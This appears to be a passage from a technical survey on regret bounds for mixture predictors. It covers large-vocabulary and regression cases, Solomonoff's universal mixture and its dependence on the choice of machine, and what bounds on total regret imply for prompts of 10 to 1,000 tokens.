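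The constant becomes useful when the text is much longer than the vocabulary. Stirling's approximation to the gamma function then reduces the formula to about (m/2) log (n/m). *Universal Lossless Compression with Unknown Alphabets* states the corresponding theorem that each parameter adds ½ log (n/m) bits if the alphabet grows more slowly than the sequence, and that the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule achieves this. For a million words from the same vocabulary, the estimate is 108,000 bits, compared with 498,000 from (d/2) log₂ n.

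For shorter texts, Szpankowski and Weinberger (2012), in *Minimax Pointwise Redundancy for Memoryless Models Over Large Alphabets*, derived the minimax regret in hindsight for all ratios of alphabet size m to sequence length n. If n is far below m, the regret is approximately n log (m/n), because almost all possible texts of this length contain few repeated words. The best source in hindsight gives each observed word a probability of about 1/n, whereas a forecaster who doesn't know which words will occur can do little better than 1/m. For 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, the regret is about 5,600 bits, or 5.6 bits per word. The regret per word grows without limit as the vocabulary grows, and Orlitsky and Santhanam (2004), in *Speaking of infinity*, studied how fast it grows.

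Most of that regret comes from not knowing which new word will appear. A forecaster could predict only the *pattern* of the text, that is, which positions repeat which earlier words. Acharya, Das and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret for patterns grows as n^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors, even when the alphabet is infinite.

### Parameters with small effects

In a vocabulary, every parameter is the probability of a separate word. In regression, all the parameters contribute to a single forecast, and many may hardly matter. Logistic regression, for instance, predicts a binary label from an input vector x by taking θ · x as the log-odds. Kakade and Ng (2004), in *Online Bounds for Bayesian Algorithms*, bound the regret of a mixture whose prior is normal with mean zero and variance v in each direction. If no input is longer than 1, the mixture's extra loss against a fixed θ is at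 most

‖θ‖²/(2v) + (d/2) ln (1 + ncv/d) nats.

The constant c is an upper bound on the curvature of the loss, and c = ¼ suffices for logistic regression. The bound holds for every n and every sequence of inputs and labels, even one an adversary picked.

When n is much larger than d, the second term grows as (d/2) ln n, as before. When n is much smaller than d, it is close to ncv/2, which does not depend on d. With 50,000 parameters, 1,000 labels, v = 1 and a θ of length 5, the whole bound is 198 bits, while assigning probability one half to every label has a total log loss of 1,000 bits.

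The proof is a smoother version of the interval argument. Kakade and Ng compare the mixture with a normal distribution centred on θ and choose its variance to balance the same two terms. When there are few data, the best variance is almost as large as the prior's. The forecaster has then narrowed the parameters down only slightly, which adds little to the bound.

Allowing a different variance in each direction gives a sharper second term, ½ ln det (I + cv Σ xₜxₜᵀ), where I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over the inputs. Only directions in which the inputs vary contribute to this term. A thousand inputs span at most a thousand directions, so the second term falls from 180 bits to 161. If all the inputs lie along one line, it falls to 4 bits. Counting directions in the data also makes sense when the model has infinitely many parameters. *Worst-Case Bounds for Gaussian Process Models*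 (Kakade, Seeger and Foster, 2005) proves regret bounds for that case.

Kakade and Ng's lower bound for linear regression contains the term (d/2) ln (1 + ⌊n/d⌋), where the brackets round down. It matches their upper bound well for long sequences but is zero when n is below d. Aggarwal (2026), in *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction*, proves upper and lower bounds that remain informative in that regime. In this model the inputs are random signs, and the log-odds of each binary outcome are a weighted sum of all past inputs. The forecaster does not know the coefficients but does know that the one for the input j steps back is at most rⱼ in size, and the rⱼ have a finite sum. The minimax expected regret is then at most

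½ Σ ln (1 + nⱼrⱼ²) nats, for j from 1 to n,

where nⱼ = n − j + 1 is the number of predictions that the coefficient affects. A mixture with independent normal priors of variance rⱼ² achieves this bound.

If nⱼrⱼ² is large, the term is roughly the logarithm of the coefficient's range divided by the accuracy with which the data determine it. If nⱼrⱼ² is below 1, the data cannot determine the coefficient, but learning it adds no more to the regret, up to a constant factor, than leaving it out. With k nonzero limits, the regret is (k/2) ln n plus a constant, which is the classical result.

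Suppose the limits are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Over 1,000 predictions, the source has 1,000 coefficients, and counting ½ log₂ n bits for each gives 4,983 bits. Aggarwal's bound is 10.9 bits, more than 90% of which comes from the first four coefficients. The lower bound is a fixed fraction of the same sum, but that fraction is only 0.0074 when the limits add up to no more than 1. The theorem therefore determines how the regret grows more precisely than it determines the regret's size at a given n.

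Slower decay makes the regret grow faster than any multiple of log n. If the limits fall as 1/j², the regret grows as the fourth root of n, because longer sequences provide enough data to estimate more coefficients. The usual approach is to keep only the most recent inputs, count log n for each of their coefficients and add the loss from ignoring the rest. In this case, it overestimates the regret by a factor of order (log n)^¾.

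## The Solomonoff mixture: the length of the shortest program

A smooth family contains too many sources for each to have positive weight, which is why its regret keeps growing with n. There are also infinitely many computer programs, but we can list them in order of length, so every source that a program can compute can have a positive weight. For a source with weight w, the bound log (1/w) is then finite and does not depend on n. Solomonoff's mixture averages over all these sources and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

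### Random programs

A *universal machine* is a computer that can simulate any other computer. The universal mixture M uses a *monotone* universal machine, which reads its input and writes its output from left to right and never erases a symbol it has written. M gives a sequence x the probability that the machine's output starts with x when the input tape is filled with fair coin flips.

Most random inputs produce nothing of interest. However, any particular ten-bit program has a chance of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, of appearing at the start of the tape. Adding up such chances gives

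M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all minimal programs p whose output starts with x.

A program is minimal if it no longer prints x when bits are removed from its end. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive the same formula without assuming a preference for short programs. They give equal weight to all programs of some large length ℓ. A program of length k can be padded to length ℓ in 2^(ℓ−k) ways without changing its output, so a program that is one bit shorter gets twice the share of the total weight.

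M also covers noisy sources, although each program has only one output for a given tape. The first bits on the tape can instruct the machine to simulate the 0.8 coin, and the machine can use the random bits that follow to decide how each flip lands. This leads to a second form of the mixture:

ξ_U(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x), summed over all sources ν in a class described below.

K(ν), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν(x) from x. No valid program can be the beginning of another, because the machine must detect where the program ends. This keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1.

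Hutter notes that M and ξ_U agree up to a constant factor. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) shows that the output distributions of universal machines fed coin flips are the same set as the universal weighted sums of the same kind as ξ_U.

### Semimeasures and the missing probability

The natural class for the sum would be all computable probability distributions, but no algorithm can list them, because it would have to identify the programs that keep producing valid probabilities forever. Leonid Levin therefore enlarged the class to one that an algorithm can list, the *lower-semicomputable semimeasures*. A semimeasure may give the continuations of a sequence less total probability than the sequence itself. "Lower-semicomputable" means that a program can approximate each value ever more closely from below, though the remaining error may be unknown. *(Non-)Equivalence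 of Universal Priors* (2011) describes a lemma that matches these semimeasures with the output distributions of monotone machines fed coin flips. The enlarged class also contains its own mixture, which *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) notes is not true of most classes.

M itself loses probability in this way. Some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing more, so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x). *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses interpreting this shortfall as the chance that the sequence ends, or as a defect to correct. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how to assign it to an extra "no symbol" outcome. Solomonoff's own correction divides each forecast by the sum of the forecasts at that position.

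M's missing probability does not weaken the bound on total regret. If M's forecasts at some position add up to m, its regret there is the regret of the corrected forecasts plus log (1/m). For m = 0.9, the second term is 0.152 bits. Neither term is negative in expectation, so a bound on M's total regret also bounds the total regret due to the missing probability, and the corrected predictor satisfies the same bound. The true source μ must still be a proper probability distribution. Hutter warns that most of his results fail if μ is a semimeasure that loses probability.

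### The bound and its variants

If μ is computable, it has a program of finite length and therefore a weight of 2^(−K(μ)) in ξ_U. By dominance, ξ_U(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x) for every sequence x, and so

Dₙ(μ‖ξ_U) ≤ K(μ) bits = K(μ) ln 2 nats, for every computable μ and every n.

For M, the bound has an additional constant that depends on the machine but not on μ or n.

If a source has a 1,000-bit program, the mixture's total regret is therefore at most 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, whether the sequence has a thousand tokens or a billion. The program may describe a grammar, or a rule that changes after the millionth token.

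*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* restates a squared-error version of the bound that Solomonoff published in 1978. For binary sequences, the relative entropy at one position, in nats, is at least twice the squared difference between the two forecasts. The expected squared differences therefore add up to at most ½ K(μ) ln 2, or about 0.35 K(μ), again up to a machine constant for M. For a 1,000-bit source the limit is 347, so the expected number of positions where the forecast is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 34,700, and these positions can be anywhere in the sequence.

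The squared-error bound alone does not limit the number of wrong guesses. Hutter considers a forecaster who knows μ and errs with probability about 1/t² at position t, while the universal predictor errs with probability about 1/t. The squared differences between these probabilities would have a finite sum. The informed forecaster's expected number of errors would also be finite, but the universal predictor's would grow without limit. Hutter rules this case out by using the relative entropy directly.

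For a deterministic source, the first formula for M gives a bound with no extra constant. Every program that prints the sequence contributes to the sum, so M's total log loss is at most the length of the shortest such program, which also bounds the number of wrong guesses. If a 1,000-bit program prints the binary digits of π, a predictor that follows M makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses over the entire infinite sequence. A forecaster who treats the digits as fair coin flips loses 1,000 bits on the first 1,000 digits.

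Noise makes the bound much less useful in practice. In a game Hutter describes, a dealer throws one of two dice, one of which shows black two times in three and the other one time in three. A fixed rule, based for example on the digits of π, determines which die the dealer throws next. A player stakes $3 on a colour and gets $5 back if it comes up, so someone who knows the rule gains 33 cents per round on average. For a player who uses the universal mixture, Hutter's bound guarantees an expected profit after about 229 rounds per bit of K(μ), or about 23,000 rounds for a 100-bit rule.

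### Other choices of weights

Hutter proves that no predictor can match a mixture on every source in its class and beat it on at least one. This holds for any positive weights, so it gives no reason to prefer 2^(−K). His argument for these particular weights compares them with another prior v that a program of K(v) bits can compute, or at least approach from below. The program for v, followed by the codeword of about log₂ (1/v(ν)) bits that v assigns to ν, is itself a description of ν, so

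K(ν) ≤ log₂ (1/v(ν)) + K(v) + a constant.

The universal bound therefore exceeds the bound for v by at most K(v) bits plus a constant. Suppose a 500-bit program lists a million sources and v weights them equally. The bound for v is 20 bits, so the universal bound is at most about 520 bits plus the constant. The extra 500 bits are negligible over a million tokens, but they make the universal bound useless for a prompt of 100 binary tokens.

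Hutter treats K(v) as a small constant, so his conclusion applies only to priors that have short programs. He concedes that the case for Occam's razor is partly a "bootstrap argument", because considering only computable sources already assumes a form of the razor.

The argument also compares bounds on regret rather than actual regrets. Hutter observes that very different weights can give almost the same mixture, because ξ_U belongs to its own class. If a prior gives ξ_U a weight of one half and divides the rest arbitrarily, its mixture has at most 1 bit more regret than ξ_U on any source, even one to which the prior gives almost no weight directly.

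### Errors that no predictor can avoid

Hutter also states that, for most sources, on the order of K(μ) errors are unavoidable. Counting strings shows why. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ binary strings of length 1,000 defines a deterministic source that prints the string and then zeros forever. Fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs are shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 of these sources has a K below 990. None has a K much above 1,017 bits plus a machine constant, because a program can contain the whole string and its length.

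Any predictor's probabilities for the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings add up to at most 1, so fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ strings can get a probability above 2⁻⁹⁹⁰. The predictor's log loss is therefore at least 990 bits on all but one in 1,024 strings. Any deterministic rule for guessing the next symbol makes at least 400 errors on all but about one string in ten billion. For most sources in this class, then, the bound of K(μ) bits is almost exact.

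These strings have no pattern to discover. The universal bound can also be far too high for other sources. Suppose the first 20 binary digits of a coin's bias match those of 0.8 and the next 1,000 are random. Its K is around 1,000 bits or more, but a million flips are not enough to distinguish it from the 0.8 coin. The mixture's regret over those flips is at most the 0.8 coin's K plus about 0.000004 bits.

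### The choice of machine

K(μ) depends on the machine that runs the programs. If machine V can simulate machine U with a 100-bit interpreter, then putting the interpreter in front of any program for U gives a program for V. K(μ) is therefore at most 100 bits greater on V than on U for every source μ, which is why the choice of machine is said to matter only "up to a constant".

A constant of 100 bits can decide every forecast in a short sequence. Let V read the first 100 bits of its tape. If they are all zeros, V runs the rest of the tape on U, and otherwise it simulates the 0.2 coin. V is universal, and its mixture is

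M_V(x) = (1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰) · ν(x) + 2⁻¹⁰⁰ · M_U(x), where ν is the 0.2 coin.

Suppose the true source is the 0.8 coin, and the first 50 flips contain 40 ones. The evidence for the 0.8 coin over the 0.2 coin is 60 bits, which is not enough to overcome a deficit of 100. V's mixture still assigns a probability of almost exactly 0.2 to the next flip being a one. Its loss so far is 60 bits more than that of the true coin, while the loss of a forecaster who always assigns probability 0.5 is only 13.9 bits more. The evidence grows by an average of 1.2 bits per flip, so the deficit lasts for at least about 83 flips. Over 10,000 flips, choosing V instead of U adds an average of at most 0.01 bits of loss per flip.

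V is one of many such examples. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2015 lemma by Leike and Hutter that mixing any lower-semicomputable prior with a universal mixture produces another universal mixture. Rathmanner and Hutter also acknowledge that for any string, however complex, some universal machine prints it from a one-bit program.

Defenders reply that such machines are artificial. Rathmanner and Hutter call a machine "natural" if it has no built-in bias towards intuitively complex strings, and they assume that any natural machine can simulate any other with a short interpreter. They admit they have no rigorous definition of "natural", and that choosing the most natural machine as the standard would be circular. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) similarly expresses the hope that the constants between natural programming languages are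 small.

Even a natural machine might have a constant too large for the bound to be useful on a prompt. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) counts 100 as a reasonable constant, "maybe even 2³⁰", but not 2⁵⁰⁰. An additive constant of 2³⁰ bits is about 134 megabytes, whereas a forecaster who gives every word the same probability loses only 15,600 bits on the 1,000-word text considered earlier.

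The defenders also reply that background knowledge can be put before the sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that if y contains everything science has recorded and x is the new sequence, the mixture's forecasts for x, given y, will hardly depend on the machine. In the coin example, a long record of other processes would remove most of V's initial preference for the 0.2 coin. But this helps only a predictor that has processed y, and the bound of K bits then applies to y and x together, not to x alone.

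*Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes the more basic objection that a sequence is simple only relative to a method of description, just as it is probable only relative to a probability distribution. On this view, choosing a machine is a way of choosing a prior, and the theory doesn't determine which one to choose.

### What no program can compute

No program can compute K(μ) for every μ. Searching for short programs can tighten an upper bound on K(μ), but a shorter candidate may still be running, and no general method can determine whether it will halt. This matters little for the regret bound, which remains valid if K(μ) is replaced by the length of any known program for μ.

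M's incomputability is more serious, because it means nobody can run the predictor. The proof uses a diagonal argument like the one the philosopher Hilary Putnam used against universal learning machines. Suppose some program could compute a predictor's forecasts for binary sequences to any desired accuracy. A second program could then run the first and always print a symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 0.51. The predictor would lose at least 0.97 bits on every symbol of this sequence, so its total loss would be infinite. But M's total loss on the sequence is finite, because a program of finite length prints it. M's forecasts therefore cannot be computable, and every computable predictor has infinite total loss on some computable sequence.

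*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) classifies how far the different versions are from being computable. A program can approach M(x) from below. M's forecast for the next symbol is a ratio of two such values, and a program can only produce guesses that converge to it, perhaps after moving up and down. A program can also produce converging guesses for the corrected forecasts, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also proves. For at least some universal machines, no program can do this for a mixture restricted to proper probability distributions, which is another reason for admitting semimeasures.

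Solomonoff called his method a "gold standard" for practical systems to approximate. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to a complete search of the game tree in chess, which no computer can carry out but still guides the design of chess programs. One approximation they cite is context tree weighting, an efficient algorithm that mixes all sources whose next-symbol probabilities depend on a limited number of recent symbols. Its regret bound covers only that smaller class, not all computable sources.

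*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that two replies given by defenders of Solomonoff prediction undermine each other. Defenders answer the objection about the choice of machine by saying that all universal mixtures agree in the long run, and the objection about incomputability by pointing to computable approximations. But no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as M, so someone who uses one cannot give the first answer. The diagonal argument supports this criticism for the class of all computable sources. An approximation may still do well on the sources that occur in practice, depending on its own class and weights.

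The bound gives no guarantee for a source that has no program. There are only countably many programs but uncountably many possible biases for a coin, so most biases have digits that no program can generate. For such a coin, K is infinite and the weight is zero. M still predicts it nearly as well as Laplace's rule does, because Laplace's rule has a short program.

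## The three bounds on the same source

A coin that lands on one with probability 0.2 is flipped 257 times, the length of the coin sequences in Feder and Urbanke's experiments. A forecaster may know that the bias is either 0.2 or 0.8 (the finite class), only that the flips are independent (the parametric class), or only that some program generates the sequence (the universal class).

### One coin, 257 flips

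The mixture of two coins has a total regret of 1 bit. By this point the data are enough to identify the coin, and the remaining regret is less than 10⁻²⁰ bits.

For the uniform prior, Clarke and Barron's formula with a Fisher information of 6.25 gives

½ log₂ (257/2πe) + ½ log₂ 6.25 = 1.96 + 1.32 = 3.28 bits,

and the exact figure is also 3.28. Knowing that only two biases are possible is therefore worth 2.28 bits over the whole sequence. Feder and Urbanke ran both exact mixtures on sampled sequences and found an average difference of 2.290 bits, with a standard error of 0.015. Their trained transformers differed by almost the same amount. They did not score the first flip, but this does not affect the comparison, because both mixtures give it probability one half.

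The universal mixture's bound, K(μ), depends on the choice of machine. If a program for independent flips takes 20 bits on the chosen machine and specifying the bias 1/5 takes another 10, K(μ) is 30 bits.

The coins with rational bias form an intermediate class that avoids this assumption. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* describes a mixture of all of them. With any positive weights, the average regret per flip tends to zero for every coin, even one with an irrational bias, because there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to any bias. If the fractions in lowest terms with denominator b equally share a total weight of 1/(b(b−1)), the coin with bias 1/5 has weight 1/80, and its bound is 6.32 bits.

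| Mixture | Total regret after 257 flips (bits) | After a million flips (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two coins | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All coins, uniform prior | 3.28 | 9.24 |
| Rational coins | at most 6.32 | at most 6.32 |
| Universal, assuming K(μ) = 30 | at most 30 | at most 30 |

### How the classes nest

The two coins belong to the family of all coins, but a uniform prior gives each individual coin zero weight. The uniform-prior mixture therefore falls further behind the two-coin mixture as the sequence grows.

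The universal mixture can never fall more than a constant behind the uniform-prior mixture. A short program can compute the parametric mixture ξ with Laplace's rule, so the whole of ξ is a single source in Solomonoff's class, with weight 2^(−K(ξ)). From this Hutter derives a bound that holds for every μ:

Dₙ(μ‖ξ_U) ≤ K(ξ) + Dₙ(μ‖ξ) bits.

If μ is computable, the bound K(μ) also applies, so the total regret is at most the smaller of K(μ) and roughly K(ξ) + (d/2) log₂ n.

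Suppose the program for Laplace's rule takes 25 bits, 5 fewer than the program for the 0.2 coin, so K(μ) is 30 bits. After 257 flips, the bound that uses Laplace's rule is 25 + 3.28 = 28.3 bits, which is lower than K(μ). It reaches 30 bits after about 2,800 flips, and from then on K(μ) is the better bound.

The bound that uses Laplace's rule also holds for a coin whose bias no program can generate. Hutter adds that the same argument works with any computable predictor in place of ξ. If the average regret per token of some computable predictor tends to zero on μ, then M's does too.

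Hutter concludes that M is at least as good as every computable mixture, apart from an additive constant. For 257 flips, that constant is 25 of the 28.3 bits, so the result is no reason to prefer M to Laplace's rule on a sequence this short.

### When a short program has the lower bound

A forecaster who uses Laplace's rule directly avoids the 25 bits, but the regret grows with n. It passes the rational mixture's 6.32 bits after about 17,500 flips. The leading term, ½ log₂ n, equals 30 bits at n = 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸ flips. With the constant terms included, the regret reaches 30 bits after about 3 × 10¹⁸ flips, which would take about a century at a billion flips per second.

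More parameters make the crossing much earlier. Setting (d/2) log₂ n equal to K gives

n = 2^(2K/d),

so the crossing length depends on the number of program bits per parameter.

Suppose someone flips 100 coins in rotation, and each has a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, in no pattern. A forecaster who uses Laplace's rule separately for each coin has 100 times the regret for one coin. After 100 flips of each coin, the leading term is (100/2) log₂ 100, or 332 bits, and the constant terms reduce this to 261 bits. A program for the source needs 100 bits to record the coins' biases. If the rest of the program takes another 100 bits, the universal bound is 200 bits, which is lower than the regret of Laplace's rule from about 42 flips per coin onwards. A forecaster who knows in advance that every bias is 0.2 or 0.8 has a class of 2¹⁰⁰ sources and a regret of at most 100 bits.

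In this example, n is the number of flips per coin. The formula would fail with only 100 flips across all the coins, as it does for a text with fewer words than the vocabulary it draws on.

### When the true source is outside the class

A small class keeps the regret low only if it contains the true source or something very close to it. For any true source μ, in the class or not, and any stand-in ν from the class, dominance gives

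Dₙ(μ‖ξ) ≤ log (1/w(ν)) + Dₙ(μ‖ν).

The first term doesn't depend on μ, and the second is the stand-in's regret. The inequality holds for every ν in the class, so the best stand-in may change with n.

If the coin has a bias of 0.4, the mixture of the 0.2 and 0.8 coins converges to the 0.2 coin, whose log loss averages 0.151 bits per flip more than the true coin's. The mixture's total regret after 257 flips is 39.8 bits, compared with 2.99 bits for the uniform prior. Feder and Urbanke calculate that after 256 flips, the regret on the next flip is still 0.151 bits for the two-coin mixture but only 0.0028 bits for the uniform prior.

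The loss is temporary if the stand-in's own regret stays bounded. Consider a coin whose bias is 0.2 for 64 flips and 0.8 from then on. The 0.8 coin has a regret of 1.2 bits on each of the first 64 flips and none afterwards, so the two-coin mixture's total regret is at most 77.8 bits, however long the sequence. After 256 flips, the mixture's regret on the next flip is about 4 billionths of a bit. With the uniform prior it is 0.081 bits, because Laplace's rule still counts the early flips.

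If the change comes after 128 flips instead, the comparison at 256 flips is reversed. The evidence from the two halves then roughly cancels, and the next-token regret is 0.57 bits for the two-coin mixture and 0.28 bits for the uniform prior. The two-coin mixture's total regret is still bounded, but its forecasts can be bad for a long time after the change.

As Hutter points out, dominance also covers weighted averages of sources in the class. If someone picks the 0.2 coin with probability 0.9 and the 0.8 coin otherwise, then keeps flipping the chosen coin, the equal-weight mixture has a regret of at most log₂ (0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. The coin with bias 0.4 is not such an average. One could imitate it by choosing between the two coins again before every flip, but the mixture is based on a single choice for the whole sequence.

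A much richer class can have the same problem. Feder and Urbanke study sources with 64 tokens in which each token stands for a pair of values, and each value follows its own Markov chain. Their mixture is given the pair for each token and learns the transition probabilities. They then relabel the tokens at random but leave the mixture's token-to-pair assignment unchanged. Under that assignment, the values no longer follow two independent chains, so no setting of the mixture's parameters fits. Its regret approaches 0.966 bits per token for one group of sources and 2.237 for another, more predictable group. Giving all 64 tokens equal probability yields a regret of 1.05 bits per token on the first group, so the mixture does only slightly better than that there, even with unlimited data.

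### Mixtures of families

A forecaster who is unsure which class is right can average the classes. Let ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on be mixtures over different families, and give family j a weight of vⱼ. The combined mixture is the weighted average of these mixtures, and dominance gives, for every family j,

Dₙ(μ‖ξ) ≤ log (1/vⱼ) + Dₙ(μ‖ξⱼ).

A mixture of m equally weighted families has regret at most log m more than that of the best family. Feder and Urbanke trace such mixtures to Boris Ryabko's 1984 work and a 1996 paper by Feder and Merhav. The table shows the total regret after 257 flips when one family is the two coins and the other is all coins.

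| True bias | Two coins (bits) | Uniform prior (bits) | Half weight on each (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 3.28 | at most 2.00 |
| 0.4 | 39.8 | 2.99 | at most 3.99 |

The combined mixture loses at most 1 bit more than the better family in either row, and it avoids the loss of nearly 40 bits.

The extra loss from not knowing the family also builds up gradually. Feder and Urbanke calculate that for their mixture of three families, the average extra loss is 0.18 bits after four predictions, and that its limit lies between 0.99 bits and the bound of 1.58 bits. In their relabelling test, relying on the wrong family adds about 1 or 2 bits of loss on every token.

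### How far to widen the class

*Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* recommends a class large enough to contain the true source, even if no predictor can do well on every source in such a class. This suits long sequences, because a constant loss per token eventually adds up to more than any fixed or logarithmic regret. In a short sequence, a slightly wrong class can be better. If the coin's bias is 0.21, the two-coin mixture does not include the true source, but using the 0.2 coin loses only 0.00045 bits per flip. The mixture's total regret stays below that of the uniform prior for about 11,000 flips.

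*Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* supports its recommendation with a class on which every Bayesian mixture fails when the truth lies outside the class. The class contains one forecaster for each binary sequence in which about a fifth of the symbols are ones. Each forecaster assigns probability 0.2 to a one as long as the data match its sequence. After the first mismatch, it predicts a third symbol, "2", with certainty. If the true source outputs one of these binary sequences, the forecaster for that sequence loses 0.722 bits per token. A mixture loses that much plus, on average, another 0.722 bits per token because it must identify this forecaster. Its total loss of 1.44 bits per token is worse than a fair coin's 1 bit. A coin that gives ones with probability 0.2, which is not in the class, loses only 0.722 bits per token.

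This failure requires an uncountable class. In a countable class, every source can have positive weight, and dominance then rules the failure out. Solomonoff's class is countable, so the universal mixture avoids the failure. For the uncountable class above, adding the 0.2 coin with a weight of one half would also prevent it, and the mixture's cumulative log loss would exceed that coin's by at most 1 bit.

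Even when the true source is in the class, a forecaster who uses one prior for all lengths may do slightly worse than a rival predictor. The book shows that the best prior keeps this disadvantage to at most about 8 log n. To prove that no constant bound holds in general, it uses the class of all binary sequences with finitely many ones. The rival in that proof is a fair coin, which loses exactly n bits on the first n symbols.

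For any prior on this class, the total weight of the sequences with a one at or after position n tends to zero as n grows. The 2ⁿ⁻¹ strings of length n that end in a one must share this weight, so at least one of them gets a probability far below 2⁻ⁿ when n is large. On such strings, the mixture's disadvantage against the fair coin eventually exceeds any constant, though it may grow extremely slowly.

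The gap between these two results is wide, especially for short sequences. At n = 257, 8 log₂ n is already 64 bits, more than any of the regrets and bounds for the 0.2 coin.

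## From a total to the error at one place in a short prompt

The bounds so far limit the sum of next-token regrets, but someone who gives a predictor 100 tokens usually cares about the regret on token 101. If the sum is at most B, this regret is also at most B, because no next-token regret can be negative. Without further assumptions, the bound on the sum gives no tighter limit for that one position, but it does limit how many positions can have a large error.

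### Averages and large deviations

Over n tokens, the average regret per token is at most B/n. For a million equally weighted sources, B is 19.9 bits, so the average over 100 tokens is at most 0.2 bits. At most 19 positions can have an expected regret of 1 bit or more.

Regret also limits errors in the probabilities themselves. The squared-error bound for the universal mixture has a counterpart for any mixture and any finite alphabet. If the forecast for one token is too high by ε, the forecasts for the others must be too low by ε in total, and Hutter shows that the regret in nats is at least half the square of the summed absolute differences, here 2ε². The expected number of positions where some token's probability is off by more than ε is therefore at most

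B/(2ε²), with B in nats.

For a million sources (13.8 nats) and ε = 0.1, the limit is 690 positions, which may include the last one in the prompt.

In a large vocabulary, most tokens have a true probability far below 0.1, so an error of 0.1 is a poor yardstick for them. The *Hellinger distance* compares square roots instead. It is the sum, over all tokens, of (√ξ − √μ)², where ξ and μ stand for the two forecasts. Hutter proves that the expected Hellinger distances add up to at most B, and that this also limits the error on the token that actually occurs:

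Σ E[(√(ξ/μ) − 1)²] ≤ B.

If the mixture gives the observed token less than a quarter of its true probability, that position contributes more than ¼ to the sum. The expected number of such positions is at most 4B, or 55 for a million sources.

An unlucky sequence may have more deviations than the expected number. Hutter cites an inequality from his work with Muchnik that bounds the probability of the summed Hellinger distance exceeding B by more than c. This probability is at most e^(−c/2), or 0.7% for c = 10. A position where some probability is off by ε has a Hellinger distance of at least ε², so with probability at least 99.3% there are at most 2,381 positions with an error above 0.1. The limit on the expected number alone would give a bound of about 100,000 positions at the same confidence level.

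### Wrong guesses and other losses

If a forecaster who knows μ makes E wrong guesses on average, a sharper form of Hutter's error bound allows the mixture at most

B + √(4EB + B²)

additional errors. For 1,000 binary tokens that the informed forecaster guesses correctly 80% of the time, E is 200, and a million sources allow 120 more errors.

That is a lot for a predictor whose regret averages 0.014 nats per token, but such cases exist. One example is a mixture that gives equal weight to every possible schedule for flipping coins with biases 0.583 and 0.417. It assigns heads a probability of one half on every flip. Its regret over 1,000 flips is only 20 bits, because the coins are nearly fair. A forecaster who knows the schedule makes 417 errors, while the mixture averages 500 over the schedules, no better than chance. The bound allows 583, which the mixture reaches if every arbitrary guess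 falls on the less likely side.

The difficulty comes from probabilities close to one half, where a tiny error changes the guess. Hutter shows that if every true probability is at least ε away from one half, the additional errors never exceed B/ε², however long the sequence. For ε = 0.3 and a million sources, the limit is 153 additional errors.

The bound on wrong guesses also holds for any other loss between 0 and 1, with E replaced by the informed forecaster's total loss. Hutter's example is a choice between an umbrella and sunglasses. Taking the umbrella gives a loss of 0.1 in sunshine and 0.3 in rain, while taking the sunglasses gives a loss of 0 in sunshine and 1 in rain, so the umbrella is better if the chance of rain is above 12.5%. If the true chance is 15% but the mixture's forecast is 10%, its user takes the sunglasses and has an expected loss of 0.15 instead of 0.13.

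At a single position with regret d nats, Hutter's bound on the extra loss is √(2d). In the umbrella example, d is 0.0122, so the bound is 0.156, almost eight times the actual difference of 0.02. Because of the square root, the bound can be large even when the regret is small. The regret must be 0.00005 nats or less for the bound to guarantee that the chance of a wrong guess rises by at most one percentage point.

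### Prompts of 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a forecaster who gives every token the same probability loses 15.6 bits per token, so a bound on average regret near that figure is useless. The table shows the bounds on average regret for three classes. The class sizes are illustrative assumptions, and nobody has measured them on real text.

| Prompt length | A million sources: 19.9 bits in total | 100 parameters: about 50 log₂ n bits in total | A source with a 10,000-bit program |
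|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 1.99 bits per token | out of range | 1,000 bits per token |
| 100 tokens | 0.199 | 3.32 | 100 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.0199 | 0.498 | 10 |

At 10 tokens, the parametric formula would give 166 bits, more than the 156 bits that the uniform forecaster loses. The formula assumes many more tokens than parameters, so the entry for 100 tokens is also only approximate. Both entries leave out the constant term.

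The bound for the 10,000-bit program is uninformative until the prompt has about 640 tokens, because 640 × 15.6 is roughly 10,000. At 1,000 tokens, it still allows an average regret of 10 bits per token, which corresponds to giving the correct token about a thousandth of its true probability.

The limit on wrong guesses is even weaker. For a deterministic source with this program it is 10,000 errors, which is no restriction on a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Each token can carry up to 15.6 bits of information about the source, but Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, explain why the limit can't in general be divided by 15.6. The source may use only two of the 50,000 tokens, and then each token reveals at most one bit.

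In many prompts only some positions matter, such as the answers in a list of questions and answers. For these prompts, Hutter conditions every source on the questions. The sources then assign probabilities only to answers, and all the bounds hold for any list of questions, even one that no probability distribution generated. The average regret is now the total divided by the number of answers. With 20 answers in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a class of a million rules for answering, it is at most 1 bit per answer. For a million sources that predict every token in the prompt, the table's average of 0.02 bits per token is much smaller but still allows a regret of 1 bit on each of 19 answers.

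### Uninformative bounds and bad predictions

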